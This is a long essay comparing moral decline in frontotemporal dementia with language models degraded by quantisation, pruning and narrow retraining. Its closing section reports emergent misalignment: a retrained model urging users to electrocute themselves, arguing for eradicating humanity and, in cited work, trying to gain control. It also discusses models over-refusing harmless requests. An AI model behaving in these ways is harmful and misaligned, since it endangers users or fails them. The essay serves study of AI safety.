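Mendez, Anderson and Shapira (2005), in *An Investigation of Moral Judgement in Frontotemporal Dementia*, compared 26 patients with the frontal form of FTD, 26 with Alzheimer's disease and 26 healthy people. Both patient groups had mild dementia. Participants rated how wrong 24 behaviors were, such as keeping extra change at a store or ignoring a hungry stranger, from 1 (not wrong) to 4 (severely wrong). They then answered the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem.

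| | FTD | Alzheimer's | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wrongness rating (24 to 96) | 62.3 | 66.2 | 64.1 |
| Would hit the switch | 21 of 26 | 23 of 26 | 26 of 26 |
| Would push the man | 15 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 5 of 26 |

The wrongness ratings did not differ reliably between the groups, so the FTD patients seem to have kept their knowledge of ordinary moral norms. Most people in every group would hit the switch. But 58 per cent of the FTD patients would also push the man, compared with 23 per cent of the Alzheimer's patients and 19 per cent of the healthy people. Mendez and colleagues conclude that FTD had weakened immediate, emotional moral judgement.

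The word "immediate" is an interpretation, since the researchers read the dilemmas slowly and did not time the answers. Willingness to push is also an ambiguous sign of lost concern, because patients who said yes explained that they were saving more lives, a reason a kind person could give. The FTD patients expressed no discomfort or conflict about either decision, which is better evidence. Worse dementia does not appear to explain who would push, because the patients who would and those who would not had similar results on the cognitive tests.

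The patients may also have lost some of their moral judgement. In other studies that Capitani and colleagues review, bvFTD patients were more lenient than healthy people towards attempted harm and harsher towards accidental harm. Suppose one woman tries to poison a colleague but serves sugar by mistake, and another serves poison that she reasonably believes is sugar. Most people blame the first much more than the second. A patient who judges mainly by what happened may blame them more equally, even though he would agree at once that poisoning people is wrong.

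### The price of a shock

Phan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy*, used a task that measures degrees of harm aversion, whereas the footbridge dilemma gives a single yes or no answer. They tested 23 patients with bvFTD and 20 with Alzheimer's disease from the same clinic. Relatives or other informants rated the patients' empathy and antisocial behaviour.

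| | bvFTD | Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Cognitive Assessment (out of 30) | 20.8 | 19.1 |
| Empathic concern | 14.5 | 24.9 |
| Taking other people's perspective | 8.3 | 18.3 |
| Patients with antisocial behaviour | 91% | 20% |

The bvFTD and Alzheimer's patients had similar overall cognitive scores, with a standardised mean difference of about 0.4 in favour of the bvFTD patients. The difference in empathic concern was very large, about 2.7 in favour of the Alzheimer's patients, though informants rated only 15 patients in one group and 17 in the other. This difference is also partly a result of how the groups were defined, because doctors diagnose bvFTD partly by loss of empathy. The shock task was not part of the diagnosis, so it gives more independent evidence.

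On each of 82 trials, a patient chose between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The patient always received the money. On some trials the shocks were for the patient and on others for another person. Phan and colleagues then described each patient's choices with a simple model:

Δ*V* = (1 − *k*)Δ*m* − *k*Δ*s*

Here Δ*m* is the extra money in the more harmful option, Δ*s* is the number of extra shocks, and Δ*V* is how much better or worse that option seems to the patient. The parameter *k* is the patient's harm aversion. A patient with a *k* of 0 would consider only the money, and one with a *k* of 1 would consider only the shocks.

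Suppose the harmful option pays 10 more units of money and gives a stranger 5 more shocks. For a patient with a *k* of 0.80,

Δ*V* = 0.20 × 10 − 0.80 × 5 = −2.0

and the model predicts that he will refuse. For a patient with a *k* of 0.47,

Δ*V* = 0.53 × 10 − 0.47 × 5 = +2.95

and he should accept. The model also implies a price for each shock, since a patient is indifferent when Δ*m*/Δ*s* = *k*/(1 − *k*). The first patient would want 4 units of money per shock, and the second would settle for about 0.9.

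These two values of *k* are illustrative, but the gap between them, 0.33, is the difference Phan and colleagues found between the groups after adjusting for age, sex and cognitive score. Their standard error of 0.13 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.59, so the direction of the difference is fairly certain, but it could be much smaller or larger than 0.33.

Patients with lower aversion to harming others tended to have less empathic concern, more callous and egocentric traits, and more rule-breaking, such as lying or stealing. They also had a thinner cortex in the right ventromedial and orbitofrontal region. Harm aversion had no detectable relation to aggressive behaviour (*p* = 0.92). Phan and colleagues suggest that aggression may stem from something else, such as strong negative emotion. Most of these correlations were calculated across bvFTD and Alzheimer's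 patients together, so they may partly reflect the difference between the two diseases. The link with callous traits remained among bvFTD patients alone.

Executive function did not predict harm aversion (*p* = 0.39), which is consistent with the patients being less concerned and not simply more confused. But Phan and colleagues measured executive function with a few items from the general cognitive test, and they list the lack of proper executive tests as a limitation.

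The bvFTD patients were also less averse to shocks for themselves, by almost the same amount (0.32). That fits other studies in which such patients minded unpleasant smells and losing money less than other people do. The disease may reduce concern for others by dulling the response to bad outcomes in general. The Swiss patient's indifference to the risks he was running fits this account. Alternatively, the patients may have wanted the money more. The model measures only the rate at which someone trades money against shocks, so a greedier patient and a more callous one can have the same *k*.

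The researchers used openly hypothetical shocks because they did not want to risk hurting patients who might be unable to communicate their pain. A considerate person might accept imaginary money for imaginary shocks, which would lower *k* in both groups. This would explain the difference between them only if the bvFTD patients were more inclined to treat the task as a game. In earlier research, healthy people given a hypothetical version of the task were still more averse to harming others than to harming themselves.

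### Crime

Patients' behaviour outside the clinic is harder to dismiss as a game. Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues (2015), in *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, searched the records of 2,397 patients at a San Francisco memory clinic for words such as "shoplifting", "police" and "trespass". They then read the matching notes and counted only behaviour that began during the illness. Besides bvFTD and Alzheimer's disease, they looked at the semantic variant of primary progressive aphasia, a related disease that begins in the anterior temporal lobes and gradually destroys knowledge of what words mean and what objects are.

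| | bvFTD (171 patients) | Semantic variant (89) | Alzheimer's (545) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any criminal behaviour | 37.4% | 27.0% | 7.7% |
| Criminal behaviour as a first symptom | 14.0% | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Behaviour that someone reported to the police | 19.9% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| Violence, including threats | 6.4% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

The rate was also high (20 per cent) among 30 patients with Huntington's disease, which damages circuits linking the frontal lobes to deeper parts of the brain. Liljegren and colleagues counted any act that broke the law or was improper enough to risk legal trouble, including public urination, whether or not it led to a conviction. Doctors may also have asked more about misconduct when they suspected bvFTD, which would have put more of the search terms into those patients' notes.

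The individual cases show why people can commit the same offence with different degrees of good will. An 83-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease filled a cart with groceries for a food bank. When she found that the store did not collect donations, she wheeled the cart out without paying, intending to take the food to a donation centre across the street. Her motive was generous, but her judgement was poor. A 59-year-old woman with bvFTD kept visiting a stranger's property after being told that she would face prosecution. She also liked to empty bags of rubbish from a moving car and watch each piece bounce on the road. She does not seem to have wished anyone harm, but she gave little weight to the owner's objections or other people's convenience.

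The pattern for violence varies across studies. In a doctoral thesis that adds 303 patients from Lund, Sweden, Liljegren concludes that physical aggression is more frequent in Alzheimer's disease than in FTD. This is compatible with a greater loss of concern in FTD, because a confused patient may strike a carer out of fear. It also fits Phan and colleagues' finding that harm aversion was related to rule-breaking but not to aggression.

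Earlier conduct, as well as the type of dementia, predicts offending after diagnosis. *Criminal Trajectories Across the Dementia Timeline*, a study of Finnish national registers, followed patients for four years after diagnosis. Among people with no recorded crime before diagnosis, the rate of offending was about three times as high in FTD as in Alzheimer's disease. In both diseases, people who had offended before diagnosis had a rate at least four times that of people who had not. Some of this difference may reflect lasting differences in character, but a few of the earlier crimes were probably symptoms of undiagnosed disease. The meta-analysis *Criminal minds in dementia* found that offending is more common early in the illness, before diagnosis, and declines afterwards. The Swiss patient followed that course, and his case is a reason not to treat the decline as a return of good will.

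Autopsies in the San Francisco study may help explain why the diagnoses differ. Of 20 patients clinically diagnosed with bvFTD and later autopsied, one had Alzheimer's disease. He had stolen, made sexual advances and been violent. Liljegren and colleagues were not surprised, because symptoms depend heavily on which area of the brain a disease affects. If they are right, Alzheimer's disease can produce the moral symptoms of bvFTD when it affects an unusual area. One case is weak evidence, especially as the man's behaviour later improved.

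### Lesions in different places

Injuries, strokes and tumours damage the brain more abruptly than dementia does, and a few people first commit crimes after such damage. Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, mapped the damage in published cases and found no single site that all the patients shared. They then used maps of the connections in healthy brains to find which regions each damaged site normally connects to, and found that the sites all belonged to one network. A second group of 23 cases, in which the timing of the crime and the lesion was less certain, supported the result.

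Harvard Gazette's *Harvard researchers intrigued by possible link between brain lesions, criminal behavior* (2017) reports that the network is involved in moral decisions but not in empathy or cognitive control, although the bvFTD findings might suggest a network for sympathy. Darby explained in VUMC News' *Brain lesions and criminal behavior linked to moral decision-making network* (2017) that the lesions were strongly connected to regions that deal with morality and with reward and punishment. Perhaps some of these patients still felt for other people but gave that feeling less weight than before when they decided what to do. Criminal behaviour is only a rough sign of lost good will, since a person can break the law out of kindness or obey it out of fear.

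The cases were also a selective sample. One expert noted in comments collected by the Science Media Centre that doctors tend to write up a patient when a lesion seems to explain a crime. They have little reason to report someone with the same lesion who committed no crime. Not everyone with damage in the network offends, and Darby and colleagues do not know how well the network would predict who will.

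### Patients who speak of kindness

Most of the evidence so far that makes bvFTD patients look indifferent comes from relatives, doctors and fixed questions. In *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* (2023), Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues interviewed seven patients and seven healthy older people for about 40 minutes each. The participants answered seven dilemmas and explained their choices and feelings. Some involved harming one person to save several, and others involved making a sacrifice, such as giving blood repeatedly to keep a stranger alive.

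The patients were no more inclined than the healthy people to choose the greater good. The patients scored 15.1 on average and the healthy people 15.7, on a scale where lower means more utilitarian. Three patients and one healthy person named kindness as the most important value they tried to live by. One patient said they tried to be as helpful as possible. Another, responding to the footbridge dilemma, thought it would be better to jump in front of the trolley than to push someone else.

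The two groups expressed different feelings, however. Patients mentioned joy ten times and guilt once, while healthy people mentioned joy twice and guilt five times. One patient found it "fantastic to save a life" by giving blood and called the decision a "no brainer". A healthy participant declined to give blood but felt sad, regretful and worried about the person who needed it. Although the patient made the more generous choice, the healthy participant showed more awareness of what was at stake for the other person.

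Antoniou and colleagues conclude that bvFTD patients' utilitarian choices can come from prosocial values and positive feeling. They suggest that weaker guilt may make it easier to care impartially about everyone's welfare. If so, choosing to push the man off the footbridge does not necessarily show callousness, and the study by Mendez and colleagues is weaker evidence of lost good will than it first seems.

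But the interviews could not show whether the patients would act on these values. It is easy to say that one would give blood, and naming kindness as a value may draw on moral knowledge, which FTD patients often keep. The patients also gave 30 explanations that the researchers judged too thin, compared with three from the healthy group, and put themselves in the place of someone in the dilemma seven times, compared with 32. Most rejected rule-breaking outright, whereas some healthy people would break a rule to help somebody. A neighbour with that flexibility would be more help to a man whose wife was having a heart attack.

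The study included only seven patients, so it cannot show what is typical of bvFTD. But it is evidence against the idea that the disease always leaves people hostile or without any wish to do good. Some patients may still want others to be well but fail to respond when a particular person is upset. For example, a husband could sincerely tell an interviewer that he lives by kindness, then keep eating while his wife cried across the table. To test this, researchers would need to observe patients with people who need help, preferably in situations where helping requires some sacrifice.

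### Double dissociation

Suppose that good will and memory both drew on a single stock of mental capacity, and that good will needed 20 units while memory needed 50. A patient who fell from 100 units to 40 would lose memory and keep good will. No patient could lose good will and keep memory, because anyone with enough capacity for memory would also have enough for good will. One group of such patients is therefore enough to refute this model. If the requirements were reversed, the model could explain bvFTD but not patients like Edith.

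Neuropsychologists call such a pair of cases a double dissociation, in which one patient or group loses ability A and keeps B while another loses B and keeps A. A single dissociation is weaker evidence that the abilities are separate, since B might be the easier task. Mendez and colleagues found both halves, with FTD patients responding less emotionally to the footbridge dilemma and Alzheimer's patients doing worse at retaining a list of words. Phan and colleagues found stronger evidence of the moral difference, but they had no separate memory test and reported only that the groups had similar overall cognitive scores.

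The dissociation between good will and intellect is a matter of degree. The groups in Mendez and colleagues' study differed only modestly in memory (6.45 against 5.65 points). Many Alzheimer's patients lose some kindness, and bvFTD patients lose some intellect, often a great deal by the end of the illness. The measures of good will are also imperfect, for the reasons shown in the interviews.

Dementia can damage moral concern and memory separately, but this doesn't show that the brain has a module for each. David Plaut explained why in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995). He studied an artificial neural network that he and Tim Shallice had trained to read words by way of their meanings. Connections from the letters produced a rough version of a word's meaning, and a loop of "clean-up" connections then corrected it. Concrete words, like the name of an animal, and abstract words,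 like the name of a virtue, all used the same connections.

The meanings of concrete words had more features in this network, so concrete words came to depend on the clean-up loop more than abstract words did. When Plaut damaged connections on the way from the letters to the meanings, the network made more errors on abstract words, because the loop could still repair many of the concrete ones. Severe damage to the loop itself caused more errors on concrete words. Plaut had therefore produced a double dissociation in a network with no separate module for either kind of word.

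He also removed the same share of connections, chosen at random, from the same part of the network many times, and the effects varied from one lesion to the next. A single damaged network could therefore give a misleading impression of what that part did. A single patient, such as Edith or the Swiss blackmailer, could be misleading in the same way.

The brain could resemble Plaut's network in this respect, with good will and memory both using many of the same regions but relying on them to different extents. A toy calculation shows what that would mean for premise 2. Let *F* be damage to the frontal and insular regions and *H* be damage to the hippocampus and its surroundings, and suppose that

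loss of good will = 0.6*F* + 0.1*H*

loss of memory = 0.3*F* + 0.8*H*

The weights are invented, but they make good will the more resistant to damage of the two overall, consistent with premise 2. The table shows 12 units of damage applied in three ways.

| Pattern of damage | *F* | *H* | Good will lost | Memory lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly frontal, as in bvFTD | 10 | 2 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| Mostly hippocampal, as in early Alzheimer's | 2 | 10 | 2.2 | 8.6 |
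| Evenly spread | 6 | 6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |

The total damage is the same in every row, but good will is lost first in one row and memory in the other two. BvFTD therefore refutes the claim that good will outlasts competence wherever the damage falls, but not the weaker claim that good will is generally more resistant to damage. Alzheimer's disease doesn't establish the weaker claim either, because the pattern in the second row could be explained equally well by the disease mostly damaging areas that good will doesn't depend on. Only evenly spread damage, as in the third row, would distinguish the two explanations, and neither disease causes it.

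## Quantised, pruned and narrowly retrained language models

Researchers can spread damage through a language model far more evenly than dementia spreads it through a brain. They can round all the weights, delete some at random or add noise of a chosen size, and run the same tests before and after. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on anyone's memory of earlier behaviour, as it can for a person with dementia. Deciding what to test is harder, because there is no agreement on what would count as kindness in a model.

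### Retention

To compare a loss of competence with a loss of good conduct, researchers need a common scale. For any test, let

retention = (score after − floor) ÷ (score before − floor)

where the floor is the score that a model could get with none of the relevant ability. On a multiple-choice test with four options, for example, the floor is 0.25. Retention is 1 if the compressed model does as well as the original, and 0 if it does no better than the floor. A researcher calculates it separately for competence and for conduct, and the dementia argument predicts that conduct will have the higher figure.

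Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, applied this correction to four small language models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights each. They used depth pruning, which removes whole layers. One model, OLMo-2-1B, lost two of its 16 layers, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 0.36 to 0.26. Its retention was

(0.26 − 0.25) ÷ (0.36 − 0.25) = 0.09

A plain ratio of the two scores would suggest that the model had kept nearly three-quarters of its knowledge, when it was almost guessing. On a test of refusing unsafe requests, which has a floor of 0.5, its score fell from 0.85 to 0.72. Retention there was

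(0.72 − 0.50) ÷ (0.85 − 0.50) = 0.63

so this model kept much more of its conduct than of its knowledge.

The measure becomes erratic when the original score is close to the floor. Llama-3.2-1B scored only 0.32 for knowledge before pruning. The test had 300 questions, so one more correct answer would have changed that model's retention by about 0.05.

### Refusal and good will

Researchers often judge a model's conduct by how often it refuses unsafe requests. Refusals are easy to count, but a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, even though it would turn away a parent who asked which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Such a model benefits nobody, and good will includes a motive to benefit others.

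Counting harmful answers has a different weakness. A model so damaged that it answers every question with a row of commas gives no harmful answers, but only because it has lost the ability to give them. The Swiss blackmailer with bvFTD became harmless in the same way when he could no longer use a computer.

Dhoka and colleagues tried to allow for both problems. They gave each model 100 unsafe requests and 100 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. If a model refuses a share *u* of the unsafe requests and a share *b* of the harmless ones, its score is

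(*u* + 1 − *b*) ÷ 2

A model that refuses everything scores 0.5, and so does one that produces only commas. With 0.5 as the floor, the retention formula simplifies to

(*u* − *b* after) ÷ (*u* − *b* before)

which is the share of the original gap between the two refusal rates that the model has kept.

Even this version can hide a large change. Before pruning, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97 per cent of the unsafe requests and 51 per cent of the harmless ones, a gap of 46 points. After pruning and one course of further training, it refused 50 per cent and 6 per cent, a gap of 44 points. Its retention was therefore about 0.96, although it had stopped refusing nearly half of the unsafe requests and had become much more useful to people with harmless ones. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on who is asking and what could go wrong, so Dhoka and colleagues recommend reporting both rates.

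A model can also refuse in words that a count of refusals misses. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, tested a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. It answered dangerous requests by calling them illegal and then offering an alternative. A program that looked for standard refusal phrases gave it a refusal rate of zero. Another program, which graded harmfulness, marked 34.5 per cent of its answers as harmful, compared with 4.8 per cent for the ordinary version. Prosvirnin and colleagues think the grader mistook some of the longer, redirecting answers for harmful instructions. If so, both programs misjudged the model because it tried to be helpful while refusing.

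They also looked inside the models before any answer began. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous request activates more words to do with risk and refusal than a randomly chosen harmless one. Both versions distinguished the two kinds of request very well, scoring 0.976 with extra safety training and 0.973 without it, where chance would be 0.5. But recognising danger is closer to moral knowledge than to care, and patients with frontotemporal dementia also showed such knowledge, rating ordinary wrongs much as healthy people did.

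Personality questionnaires, which researchers use with dementia patients, are an unpromising substitute. *When Personality Meets Quantization* (2026) found that the personality labels of quantised models varied with the quantisation, the wording of the prompt and the method used to select words, and it warns against treating the labels as fixed traits. The compression studies below measure conduct, mostly refusal, so they give only indirect evidence about anything like a motive.

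### Rounding the weights

Early results for quantisation were fairly encouraging. According to Prosvirnin and colleagues, Hong and colleagues (2024) found that moderate 4-bit quantisation sometimes preserved or even improved a model's trustworthiness compared with coarser compression. Prosvirnin's team found similar results. In four ordinary models, the share of harmful answers changed by less than two percentage points at four bits. The models' ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones barely changed at eight bits. At four bits it fell noticeably only in the smallest model, from about 0.90 to 0.85, though words associated with complying became more prominent on dangerous requests in three of the four models.

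Prosvirnin and colleagues also tested a model whose tendency to refuse had been deliberately removed. Rounding its weights to four bits slightly reduced its share of harmful answers, from 90.4 to 87.5 per cent. They suggest that the removal depended on a precise edit to the weights, which rounding partly erased. If so, rounding may weaken any finely tuned change to a model, whether the change made it better or worse.

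Other quantised models lost far more of their tendency to refuse. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, asked whether a developer could skip safety tests on a quantised model that still writes well. The study covered 45 compressed versions of six models. In ten versions, a standard measure of text quality changed by no more than about two points, while refusal of harmful requests dropped by 11 to 68 percentage points. The table shows five of the ten. The quantisation methods AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to decide how to round each weight, here to four bits.

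| Model and format | Change in text quality (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

This looks like the reverse of what the dementia argument predicts, but the quality measure is a weak test of competence because it compares a model's wording with a reference answer. Rounding is unlikely to make a model more skilful, so the eight-point rise probably reflects a change of style or length. The study does show that a developer who checked only quality might release a version that had lost most of its refusals.

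The damage also depended heavily on the format. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions were among the ten failures. In a different family of formats, no version with four or more bits failed, and the refusal rate, as judged by another AI model, changed by less than three points in all of them. Kadadekar also found no consistent relation between quality and safety. Every pair of quality and safety measures rose and fell together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 89.9 per cent of the answers it relabelled and did not change the verdict on any of the ten versions. But no human checked the labels, and the largest models had only about seven billion weights.

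Rounding a model's weights might weaken refusal only because any disturbance of that size would. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested this in three models with three to four billion weights each. If *W* is the original weights and *E* is the rounding error, the quantised model uses *W* + *E*. Kaya compared it with versions whose errors were the same size but were either shuffled or replaced by random noise. Another version used *W* − *E*, which moves each weight as far as rounding does, but in the opposite direction.

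Two models behaved differently when quantised to four bits. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 per cent of requests written to get round its safety training, down from 45.0 per cent. When a reply had already begun to comply with a harmful request, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2 per cent of the time, up from 18.0 per cent.

| Change to the weights | Llama: complies with such requests (points) | Qwen: continues a harmful reply (points) |
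|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error | −10.3 | +6.2 |
| Random errors of the same size, average of six | −1.1 | +0.4 |
| Rounding error reversed | +3.7 | −3.0 |

The random errors had almost no effect on average, while reversing the real error reversed the estimated change. Neither reversed version differed significantly from the original model, but both differed clearly from the real quantised model. Making the real error larger or smaller changed behaviour roughly in proportion. The shifts were therefore specific to the pattern of rounding, not a general weakening that any damage of that size would cause.

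Llama's judgement had not improved, because it also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests that were phrased like attempts to get round its safety training. It treated plainly worded harmless requests as before, so it seemed to be reacting to the phrasing. Human labels also showed that Qwen had become worse, but put the increase at 19.4 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 6.0 to 33.4, so its size is very uncertain.

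Kaya measured competence by how much probability each compressed model gave to the original's harmless answers. Llama lost the least competence but changed the most on requests meant to get round its training. At half the real rounding error, its loss of competence was almost undetectable, but its compliance with those requests had already fallen by 5.8 points, so its conduct was not simply declining along with its competence.

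Of these experiments, the random errors come closest to evenly spread damage, and they left refusal about the same on average. This is mildly reassuring about how robust conduct is. But individual random versions of Llama shifted refusal by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, and the damage was too mild to destroy much competence. To find out whether conduct or competence lasts longer, researchers would have to increase the noise until one of them failed.

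### Removing layers and weights

Pruning can do enough damage for such a comparison, but the damage is uneven when engineers choose what to remove. Dhoka and colleagues removed between an eighth and a quarter of each model's layers, choosing those that changed the signal passing through them least, and tested five skills and refusal. The table shows retention above the floor.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | OLMo-2-1B |
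|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Producing structured data | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Knowledge | −0.05 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Refusing unsafe requests but not harmless ones | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.64 |

The five skills average about 0.10 for Llama and Qwen, 0.27 for SmolLM2 and 0.26 for OLMo. Conduct did better than that average in all four models, although the difference in SmolLM2 is too small to matter. These results fit the conclusion of the dementia argument better than any others here for compressed models.

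But some skills are harder to demonstrate than others. A model gets no credit for a long calculation if it makes one slip, but it is credited with a refusal if a stock phrase appears in its first 300 characters. The ability to follow instructions survived about as well as refusal did, and SmolLM2 kept 68% of its knowledge but only 29% of its conduct. Conduct would have looked remarkably durable if the researchers had compared it only with mathematics, but fragile if they had compared it only with SmolLM2's knowledge.

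The pruned models still refused some unsafe requests, but not enough to be relied on. They refused between 29 and 51 per cent, compared with between 66 and 97 per cent for the original models. Dhoka and colleagues did not check whether the answers to the other requests were harmful, and a model that has lost its ability to do mathematics may also give faulty instructions for committing crimes.

They then trained the pruned models briefly on answers written by the original models. After a million tokens of training, split evenly among six kinds of material, the refusal scores, uncorrected for the floor, returned to between 96 and 104 per cent of their original values. Mathematics scores recovered to between 15 and 38 per cent. More than four times as much training raised them only to between 29 and 58 per cent.

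The training material included harmful requests with the original model's responses, so the researchers had directly retaught refusal. The result therefore does not show that good conduct had survived the pruning intact. Qwen also relearned its habit of refusing harmless requests, and refused 59 per cent of them after the short training. Under a different plan with no safety examples, it refused only half of the unsafe requests. A pruned model's conduct therefore depends on what its engineers choose to retrain as well as on what they remove.

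In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) measured fairness instead of refusal. They used more than 12,000 questions that invite a stereotyped answer. A model might be told that a grandfather and his grandson were trying to book a taxi, then asked which of them found the phone difficult. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that guesses at random among the three options will choose the stereotype about a third of the time.

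The researchers removed individual weights from three models. One method, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signals that usually reach it, then deletes the weights with the lowest scores. When it removed half the weights of Mistral-7B, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose by only 3.5 per cent. But the share of stereotyped answers rose from 28.2 to 51.9 per cent, well above the rate for guessing, so checking perplexity alone would have missed the change.

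Rath and Maliakkal call this the "Smart Pruning Paradox", because the method that best preserved language ability also produced the most bias. At that level of pruning, however, the pattern appeared in only one of the three models. The other two, Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini, gave almost exactly as many stereotyped answers as before but became worse at predicting text, with perplexity rising by 46.5 and 27.6 per cent respectively.

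At 70 per cent pruning, all three gave more stereotyped answers than the originals. The researchers report that 47 to 59 per cent of previously unbiased questions now drew a stereotyped answer at least once in five attempts, but a model guessing at random among three answers each time would do so on about 87 per cent of questions (1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.87). Gemma chose the stereotype 33.2 per cent of the time, almost exactly the rate for guessing. It may have lost the judgement needed to notice that a question had no answer, without acquiring a preference for stereotypes.

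Random deletion is more informative for premise 2 because it does not protect any particular ability. In all three models, removing 30 per cent of the weights at random ruined their command of language, and their answers to the questions about stereotypes fell to chance. Fairness and skill were lost together, so these results do not show good conduct surviving in a model that has lost its skill. Removing fewer weights, but enough to cause some harm, might still show one failing before the other.

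### A compact set of weights for harm

Whether a model's conduct survives pruning may depend on how the model stores it. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) used pruning as neurologists use lesions, to find out what depends on a particular part. They estimated how much each weight contributed to harmful answers and to ordinary tasks, then removed weights that mattered for harmful answers but not for ordinary tasks.

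Removing about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion, sharply reduced harmful answers. Performance on ordinary tests mostly held up, with the largest drop in following instructions. The pruned models also refused more harmless requests, including some about money. Greater caution does not fully explain the reduction, because harmful answers still fell sharply when the researchers prevented the models from refusing. The models then often produced incoherent text, which would again look like good conduct to anyone counting only harmful answers.

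The weights that the researchers found using requests for malicious software also contributed to hate speech and instructions for physical injury. Removing a random set of similar-sized weights did not have the same effect as removing these.

Safety training seems to produce much of this arrangement. Orgad and colleagues found that the weights for harmful answers were easier to separate from the rest after safety training than before. Across a series of saved versions of one model, the separation grew gradually and became clearer after training that taught the model to prefer good answers to bad ones. They call this "mechanistic compression", meaning that the model stays the same size but its ability to produce harm is concentrated in fewer weights, which aren't needed for other tasks.

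The pruned models could still detect a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it, so producing harm was also separate from recognising it. Damage to either harmful generation or refusal left the other intact. This is a double dissociation, though Plaut's network shows that this need not mean two self-contained modules. The pruned weights are necessary for much harmful output but cannot produce it alone. Further training on harmful examples largely restored harmful generation, which suggests that most of the underlying knowledge remained.

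Orgad and colleagues traced refusal to a short run of consecutive layers, while harmful generation was spread across more of them. If good conduct were more robust than skill because many interchangeable weights supported it, we would expect refusal to be widely distributed. They also failed to separate factual knowledge from other abilities as they had separated harmful generation. These findings don't support redundancy, though some other feature might still protect good conduct. They also suggest one reason why depth pruning might affect refusal differently between models, since the removed layers may or may not include those that refusal depends on.

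Being unable to do harm is not the same as having good will either. A man who loses his voice can no longer insult his neighbours, but he may dislike them as much as before.

### Training on a narrow task

A model's conduct can also change without compression. Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

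*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that came with a harmless educational reason. Insecure code alone therefore does not explain the change. The model may have learned something closer to "give people harmful things without telling them" and applied it elsewhere.

*Follow the Gradient* summarises a related explanation from Soligo and colleagues (2026). Models given different kinds of bad training converge on a similar internal pattern for general misbehaviour. Soligo and colleagues argue that this broad pattern is more stable, and fits the training examples better, than one confined to the narrow task. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also describes earlier work that found similar patterns in separately trained models and influenced the models' behaviour by altering those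 patterns.

Orgad and colleagues found a sparse set of weights behind this effect too. When they removed those weights before the bad training, the model still learned the narrow behaviour but misbehaved less elsewhere. They identified weights using bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, and removing the weights found with one subject often helped when the model was trained on another. Removing the weights for harmful answers to harmful requests did not help, so complying with such requests and misbehaving more widely after narrow training appear to have different sources.

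The evidence that skill survives is less direct. Researchers normally count an answer as misaligned only if another model also judges it coherent, but a model that has become less capable can still give coherent answers. Domingues and colleagues warn that the usual tests can fail to distinguish misalignment from lost capability, and that the reported rate of misalignment depends on the questions, the judge and the cut-off scores. Their benchmark measures capability separately and covers eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 test items. They applied it to eight models and 13 sets of training data.

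They also trained comparison models on good answers to the same questions, and these showed almost no broad misalignment. The misalignment therefore seems to come from the bad answers in the training data rather than from retraining itself. Models with the same overall rate of misalignment could still misbehave in very different ways. Domingues and colleagues describe earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to try to gain control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice made directly harmful recommendations.

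A misaligned model may behave badly in many unrelated conversations and remain fluent. This resembles bvFTD, in which conduct can deteriorate broadly without a matching loss of intellect.

The causes are very different, however, because bvFTD destroys brain tissue while emergent misalignment is learned. A closer human comparison might be a young salesman who joins a dishonest firm, is taught to cheat pensioners and begins to treat his friends badly too. The behaviour also differs. Many bvFTD patients seem indifferent to other people and some still speak sincerely of kindness, whereas a model that argues for eradicating humanity produces something that looks like malice. Clinicians can also ask a patient's family whether he used to care about them, while researchers know only that a model used to give better answers.

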